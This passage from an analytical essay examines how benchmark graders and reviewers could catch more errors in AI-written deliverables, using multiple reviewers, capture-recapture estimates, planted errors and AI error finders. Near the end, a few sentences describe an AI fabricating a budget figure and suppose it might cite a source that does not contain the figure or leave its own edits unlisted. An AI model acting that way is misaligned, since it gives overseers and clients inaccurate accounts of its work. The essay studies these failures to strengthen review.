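The savings estimate similarly favors human work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a human's deliverable and the possibility that this deliverable is unsatisfactory too. If a supervisor spent the same 109 minutes reviewing human work, the gain for GPT-5 would be 1.20 times at a win rate of 39% and 1.13 times at 34%, both above the published 1.12.

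A second objection is that clients miss errors too. If neither the grader nor the client ever notices a wrong figure, the client is satisfied, and a preference test should arguably predict client satisfaction. This is a strong argument for time savings, because if only one missed error in ten ever came to light, each discovered error would have to take up about 147 hours to cancel GPT-5's saving.

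A missed error can still do harm when someone acts on the figure. The charity's board would approve the memo's $830,000 budget, and the office would spend $918,000 whether or not anyone traced the difference to the salary formula. Clients also have much longer than a grader's 109 minutes to find an error, and other people may read the work, as when an outside academic checked the references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government. GDPval's graders never learn what happened after the comparison, so the test can't measure how often someone would later have found an error they missed.

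## Trials of ways to catch more errors

Benchmark designers and firms could catch more errors by adding reviewers, telling them what to look for or giving them software that finds errors. Benchmark designers can also plant errors to measure how well their graders find them. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on program code, research papers and medical reports, so it's uncertain how much any of them would help someone checking a report, a workbook and a slide deck together.

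### Adding reviewers

If each reviewer finds a share d of the errors, and reviewers miss errors independently of each other, then k reviewers together find a share of

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

With d at 50%, two reviewers find 75% of the errors and three find 87.5%.

Real groups usually find fewer errors than the formula predicts because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose half the errors in a workbook are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any easy error and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. A single reviewer finds 50% of the errors on average. Three reviewers find nearly all the easy errors but only 27% of the hard ones, or about 64% overall. Six reviewers find 73%, although the formula predicts 98%. Panko's groups of three also fell short of the formula.

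Three GDPval gradings of 109 minutes each take about five and a half hours, or 81% of the time that experts said the work itself takes. But GDPval already pays three graders for each sample, so at little extra cost it could ask each grader to list the errors they find and then show all three the combined list. Checking a specific claim, such as that the salary range stops at row 12, takes about a minute.

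The second look would also control false alarms. If each grader has a 5% chance of wrongly calling a sound deliverable flawed, the chance that at least one of three does so is 14%. If graders also ranked the deliverables before seeing the list, OpenAI could count how many votes changed because of the extra errors.

### Estimating how many errors are left

Comparing two reviewers' separate lists, as Aurigemma and Panko recommend for spreadsheets, also gives an estimate of how many errors neither found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in the next catch are marked.

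The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number they have in common. If one reviewer finds six errors, another finds five and three are on both lists, there are about ten errors in all. The two reviewers have found eight of them (6 + 5 − 3), so about two remain.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers find the same easy errors. If the workbook above has ten errors, half of them hard to find, each reviewer finds five on average, and about four of those are on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about six errors, but the two reviewers have already found about six different errors. They would conclude that almost none are left, when about four remain.

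The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer reads the formulas and the other checks the figures against their sources, their lists will share few errors even if both work well. If the lists share none, no estimate can be calculated.

With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the two lists of six and five errors had shared two errors, the estimate would have been 15, and if they had shared four, it would have been 7.5. The method is therefore of little use for deciding whether one budget is ready to send. Pooling the lists from hundreds of deliverables in a benchmark would give a steadier estimate, but it would still leave out errors nobody can find.

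### Checklists and assigned reading

Controlled experiments in software inspection have found little benefit from checklists. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers with a checklist found about 35% of the defects in a program, and reviewers who read it however they liked found about 43%. The differences in defects found, effort and false alarms were not statistically significant. The paper also describes two earlier experiments, one by Porter and Votta and one by Lanubile and Visaggio, in which checklists did not help reviewers of software requirements.

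*Less is More* (2022), a paper on finding security flaws in code, suggests that checklist items irrelevant to the work under review might make reviewers perform worse. With financial workbooks, many items on a general checklist would be irrelevant to any given file.

Porter and Votta also tested a third approach, the scenario method, which gives a reviewer a procedure for finding one kind of fault. It did better than the other two. For the charity's budget, one person might recalculate every total from the reference files, another might compare each accounting choice with the finance policy, and a third might go through the request line by line. Scenarios may have worked better than checklists because they tell reviewers what to do instead of only naming the errors.

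With assigned reading, if the one assigned reader misses an error, there may be no one else to catch it. In auditing, Bamber and Ramsay found that giving each rank of auditor its own kind of error to look for didn't make reviews more efficient.

AI reviewers seem to find more errors when told what to look for. In Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, models reviewed scientific papers with planted errors. Some got only a one-sentence request for a referee report, while others got a 471-word prompt that named four kinds of error to check for. With the longer prompt, the share of errors found by single models rose by 8 to 16 percentage points on astrophysics papers and by 12 to 38 points on machine-learning papers. But on the astrophysics papers, the share of their flags that were false also rose, from 1–9% to 17–27%.

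A GDPval grader would probably benefit most from a list of everything the request asks for, because omissions are hard to see in the deliverable itself. The task writer could make this list once, and graders could use it for every model. It would need space for other errors, since a grader might otherwise stop looking at the end of the list.

### Planting errors in the grading queue

None of these remedies gives a benchmark the detection rate it needs to correct its win rate. It could measure that rate by mixing altered deliverables into its graders' ordinary work:

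1. Choose deliverables that have passed a strict check, and make a copy of each with one planted material error.
2. Give the altered copy to some graders and the original to others, with the same competing deliverable.
3. After the ranking, ask every grader whether each deliverable has a material error, and where.
4. Leave the comparisons with altered copies out of the published win rate.

The share of altered copies that graders mark as flawed gives an estimate of d in the correction formula, and the share of originals they mark as flawed gives an estimate of f. The difference in how often originals and altered copies win measures whether graders who notice an error let it affect their ranking.

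OpenAI's researchers don't report a test like this for GDPval. The closest example with human experts is *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. Experts detected 29% of the ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They changed their own rating in only 21% of the cases where the AI's was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. Noticing an error therefore had little effect on the experts' verdicts, as with the police supervisors who reviewed AI-assisted reports. Checking one rating against a video is much simpler than checking a workbook against its sources, so these detection rates don't apply to workbooks.

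#### What to plant

It is easy to plant errors that are too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, but discarded the first set because the models found them too easily. The harder set included deletions, such as removing a sentence on how the researchers calculated their main measure.

In an earlier study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this check, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

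The inserted bugs were more severe on average than natural bugs that raters had caught in ordinary work, and harder for people to spot. The natural bugs were bound to be easier to spot because someone had already found them. A benchmark could use both kinds, though the inserted bugs would probably give too low an estimate of the detection rate and the natural bugs too high an estimate.

A realistic set of errors can't consist mainly of mistyped numbers, because misread instructions caused 44% of the wrong workbooks that Poeltl and colleagues examined. More serious errors also aren't always easier to find. In one category of the machine-learning papers, AI reviewers found 71% of the "subtle" errors, such as typos, but only 45% of the "clear" ones, such as a result that didn't match the method.

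A benchmark could also use real AI errors. When a strict check finds a wrong total in an AI-written workbook, an expert can correct it in a copy, which leaves two versions that differ only by that error. This takes more expert time than planting an error, and it works only for errors the strict check can find.

#### How many to plant

If graders detect half of the planted errors, the margin of error for that rate is about ±98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of planted errors. The last column below applies this margin to the earlier example in which graders reported an AI win rate of 52.4% and the corrected rate was 45.6%.

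| Planted errors, each graded once | Margin on a 50% detection rate | Grading time at 109 minutes each | Pay at $40 an hour | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | 45 hours | $1,800 | 36% to 50% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 182 hours | $7,300 | 42% to 48% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 727 hours | $29,000 | 44% to 47% |

A hundred planted errors would be enough to show that the reported win rate in this example is too high. They would make up only about 5% of the 1,980 comparisons that GDPval collects for each model, so graders would have little reason to expect them. However, the ranges are too narrow because they leave out chance variation in the graders' other marks and in the false alarm rate. Measuring the false alarm rate would require grading the same number of originals, which would double the amount of grading. Measuring separate detection rates for AI and human deliverables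 would require another set of planted errors.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reader finds. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted 64 errors in 100 reports. One radiologist found 44 of them, or 69%, with a confidence interval from 56% to 79%. The same radiologist found nine of the 12 planted omissions, or 75%, with a wider interval from 43% to 93%.

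Planting errors can cost almost nothing. Zubeldia and colleagues used AI models to insert 177 errors in one set of papers for $0.87 and 180 in the other for about $40. Planting an error in a workbook is harder, because everything that depends on the wrong cell has to change too, and an expert would have to confirm that the result is wrong in the intended way.

### What AI error finders catch

Litvak's test used 11 AI systems as the reviewers. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the worst found 30. All 11 together found 93.

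Combining different systems helped, but less than it would have if they had missed errors independently. In that case, the nine general-purpose configurations in the ranking would almost certainly have found all 100 errors between them, but the general models found 91. Running the same model three times added nothing. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the scoring by hand, so differences of a few errors between systems mean little.

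All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure the researchers had taken. A careful reviewer would ask whether there were other measures, but no system's output raised this question.

Omissions are easier to find when another part of the file points to them. In the radiology study, a typical omission was a finding described in the body of the report but missing from its conclusion. The AI model DeepSeek-R1 found three of the 12 omissions when its prompt had no examples, and all 12 when the prompt included six sample reports. The charity's missing second budget is similar because the request mentions that budget, so an error finder that receives the request along with the deliverable has a better chance of noticing the omission than one that receives the deliverable alone.

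Litvak did not measure false alarms, which determine how much work the tool creates for people. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some comments that didn't match a planted error may have been right, since the original papers had flaws. But a person who spent two minutes on each comment would need an hour and 42 minutes per paper, almost as long as a GDPval grading.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then tested 12 reviewing systems on these and on clean copies. The best found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% in the machine-learning papers. Two small models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3%. On the clean copies, for most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these were false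 in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Other AI models decided whether each review had found the planted error. A researcher checked 132 of these decisions for one paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had given credit that the researcher would not have given, so the detection rates may be a little high.

For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a GPT-5 checker on published AI research. They reviewed 316 of its flags and confirmed 263 as real mistakes. They had built the checker themselves, which could have made them too willing to confirm its flags.

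| Study | Planted errors | Share the AI found | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100, in psychology papers | 30% to 71%, and 93% pooled | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357, in astrophysics and machine-learning papers | Up to 71% and 81% | Under 10% for most systems, on clean copies |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90, in AI research papers | 60% | 17%, on published papers |
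| Shen and colleagues | 64, in radiology reports | 61% without examples, 84% with them | 43%, on 800 real reports |

Shen and colleagues ran the only study in the table that gave people the same errors to find. Twelve radiologists found between 36% and 94% of the errors. The four residents found 36% to 53%, and the four senior radiologists found 72% to 94%. When given examples, DeepSeek-R1 did better than the residents and about as well as the senior radiologists. The fastest radiologist took 109 seconds per report and the slowest took 193, while the model took about 92 seconds without examples.

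The same study shows that flags become less reliable in ordinary work, where errors are rarer and a tool has more sound reports to flag by mistake. In the test, where half of the reports had an error, about 92% of the flags from DeepSeek-R1 with examples were right. On 800 real reports, it flagged 207, and 117 of those flags (about 57%) were right.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) simulates an even harder case, in which 4.8% of the comments in a set of peer reviews contain a factual error. Among the 5% of comments that the tool rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample, but still only about 10% to 14% of those comments were wrong.

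The tools are cheap enough that price hardly matters. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per psychology paper. The most thorough system that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, their own Skepthical, cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes. The commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and found fewer errors than GPT-5.5, though it found some that the general models missed.

### People working with an error finder

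An error finder that catches 70% of errors and a person who catches 50% would together catch 85% if they missed errors independently and the person kept searching as before, but it is doubtful that the person would do so.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested automated help with code review on 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems, from poor documentation to faulty logic, in 12 short programs and collected 72 reviews. Some developers reviewed a program without help, and some started from a review by ChatGPT. Others started from a list that correctly identified every planted problem, and were told that software had written it. Each developer reviewed different programs under different conditions.

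Developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. With its help, they found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones. They mostly looked at the parts of the code its issues covered, while reviewers without help commented on much more varied parts. The help didn't make them more confident or save time. Even developers given a complete and correct list of issues took as long as those with no list, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

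The trial had only 24 reviews per condition, and most of the planted problems were about how easy the code would be to maintain, so it could have missed a modest gain on serious errors. The ChatGPT reviews came from GPT-4, which is far behind current models. A better tool would point out more of the serious problems, but it could make reviewers less likely to check the rest of the code.

McAleese and colleagues had more encouraging results with contractors who reviewed AI-written code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. Working alone, they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software the code relied on. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors who started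 from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone. The assisted reviews were no more complete than the critic's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

The same study suggests that work can still contain serious errors after one reviewer has passed it. People looked again at ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless" but in which the critic claimed to find a problem. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without the critic, second raters gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The gap overstates how much the critic improved people's judgment, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Some people may also have accepted a convincing but false criticism.

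Reviewers who check only what a tool flags will miss the errors it can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance program. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with reviews of flagged cases only, and 25 did when staff also did ordinary reviews. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27, because it couldn't detect some kinds of error. The rates are assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any tool that can't detect some errors.

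Showing the AI's list only after the reviewer has finished a first pass could protect the reviewer's own search, but neither trial tested that order. It would take longer, and error-finding tools may already slow people down in ordinary work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but changes took longer on average to close. Developers also reported faulty and irrelevant comments.

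### Links to sources and records of changes

Reviewers could also check more figures if each one took less time. Suppose a link to the source cuts the time from two minutes to 30 seconds. In an hour, a reviewer could then check 120 of a report's 300 figures instead of 30. If three figures are wrong, the chance of checking at least one of them rises from 27% to 79%. If the reviewer recognises 60% of the wrong figures they check, the chance of noticing at least one rises from 17% to 56%. The 30 seconds is a guess, because none of these trials timed people with and without links.

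The trial with the correct list of problems suggests that the saving would be smaller. With a link, the reader doesn't have to search for the source but still has to decide whether it supports the figure. People also may not use the working even when they can see it. Galletta and colleagues found that students who could see a spreadsheet's formulas did no better than students who saw only the numbers.

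AI reviewers don't always open the sources they have access to. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, a coding agent, detailed reviewing instructions and access to arXiv, a public archive of research papers. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code never retrieved a cited paper and found 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which is built to retrieve cited papers, found 47%. In the machine learning test, where the models seem to know the literature better, Claude Code found 60% and Skepthical found 53%.

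If people behave similarly, links will help most with figures outside the reviewer's own field, but only if the reviewer follows them. A benchmark could require graders to follow the links by asking them to record where in the reference files they found each of ten figures. At two minutes per figure, that would add 20 minutes to each grading.

Links also make fabricated figures easier to catch. If every other figure in the charity's memo had a source, the $81,000 average would stand out for lacking one. An AI system might instead link the figure to a real document that doesn't contain it, but the reviewer would then need to search only that document to find out.

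When an AI system edits an existing file, a list of changes would let reviewers check only the entries that differ. Such a list would have exposed the altered ledger amounts in the tests by Laban and colleagues. Software should produce the list by comparing the two files, because a model that changes an amount by accident is unlikely to list it. The comparison takes seconds, but it requires an earlier version, so it can't help with a report that the AI wrote from scratch.
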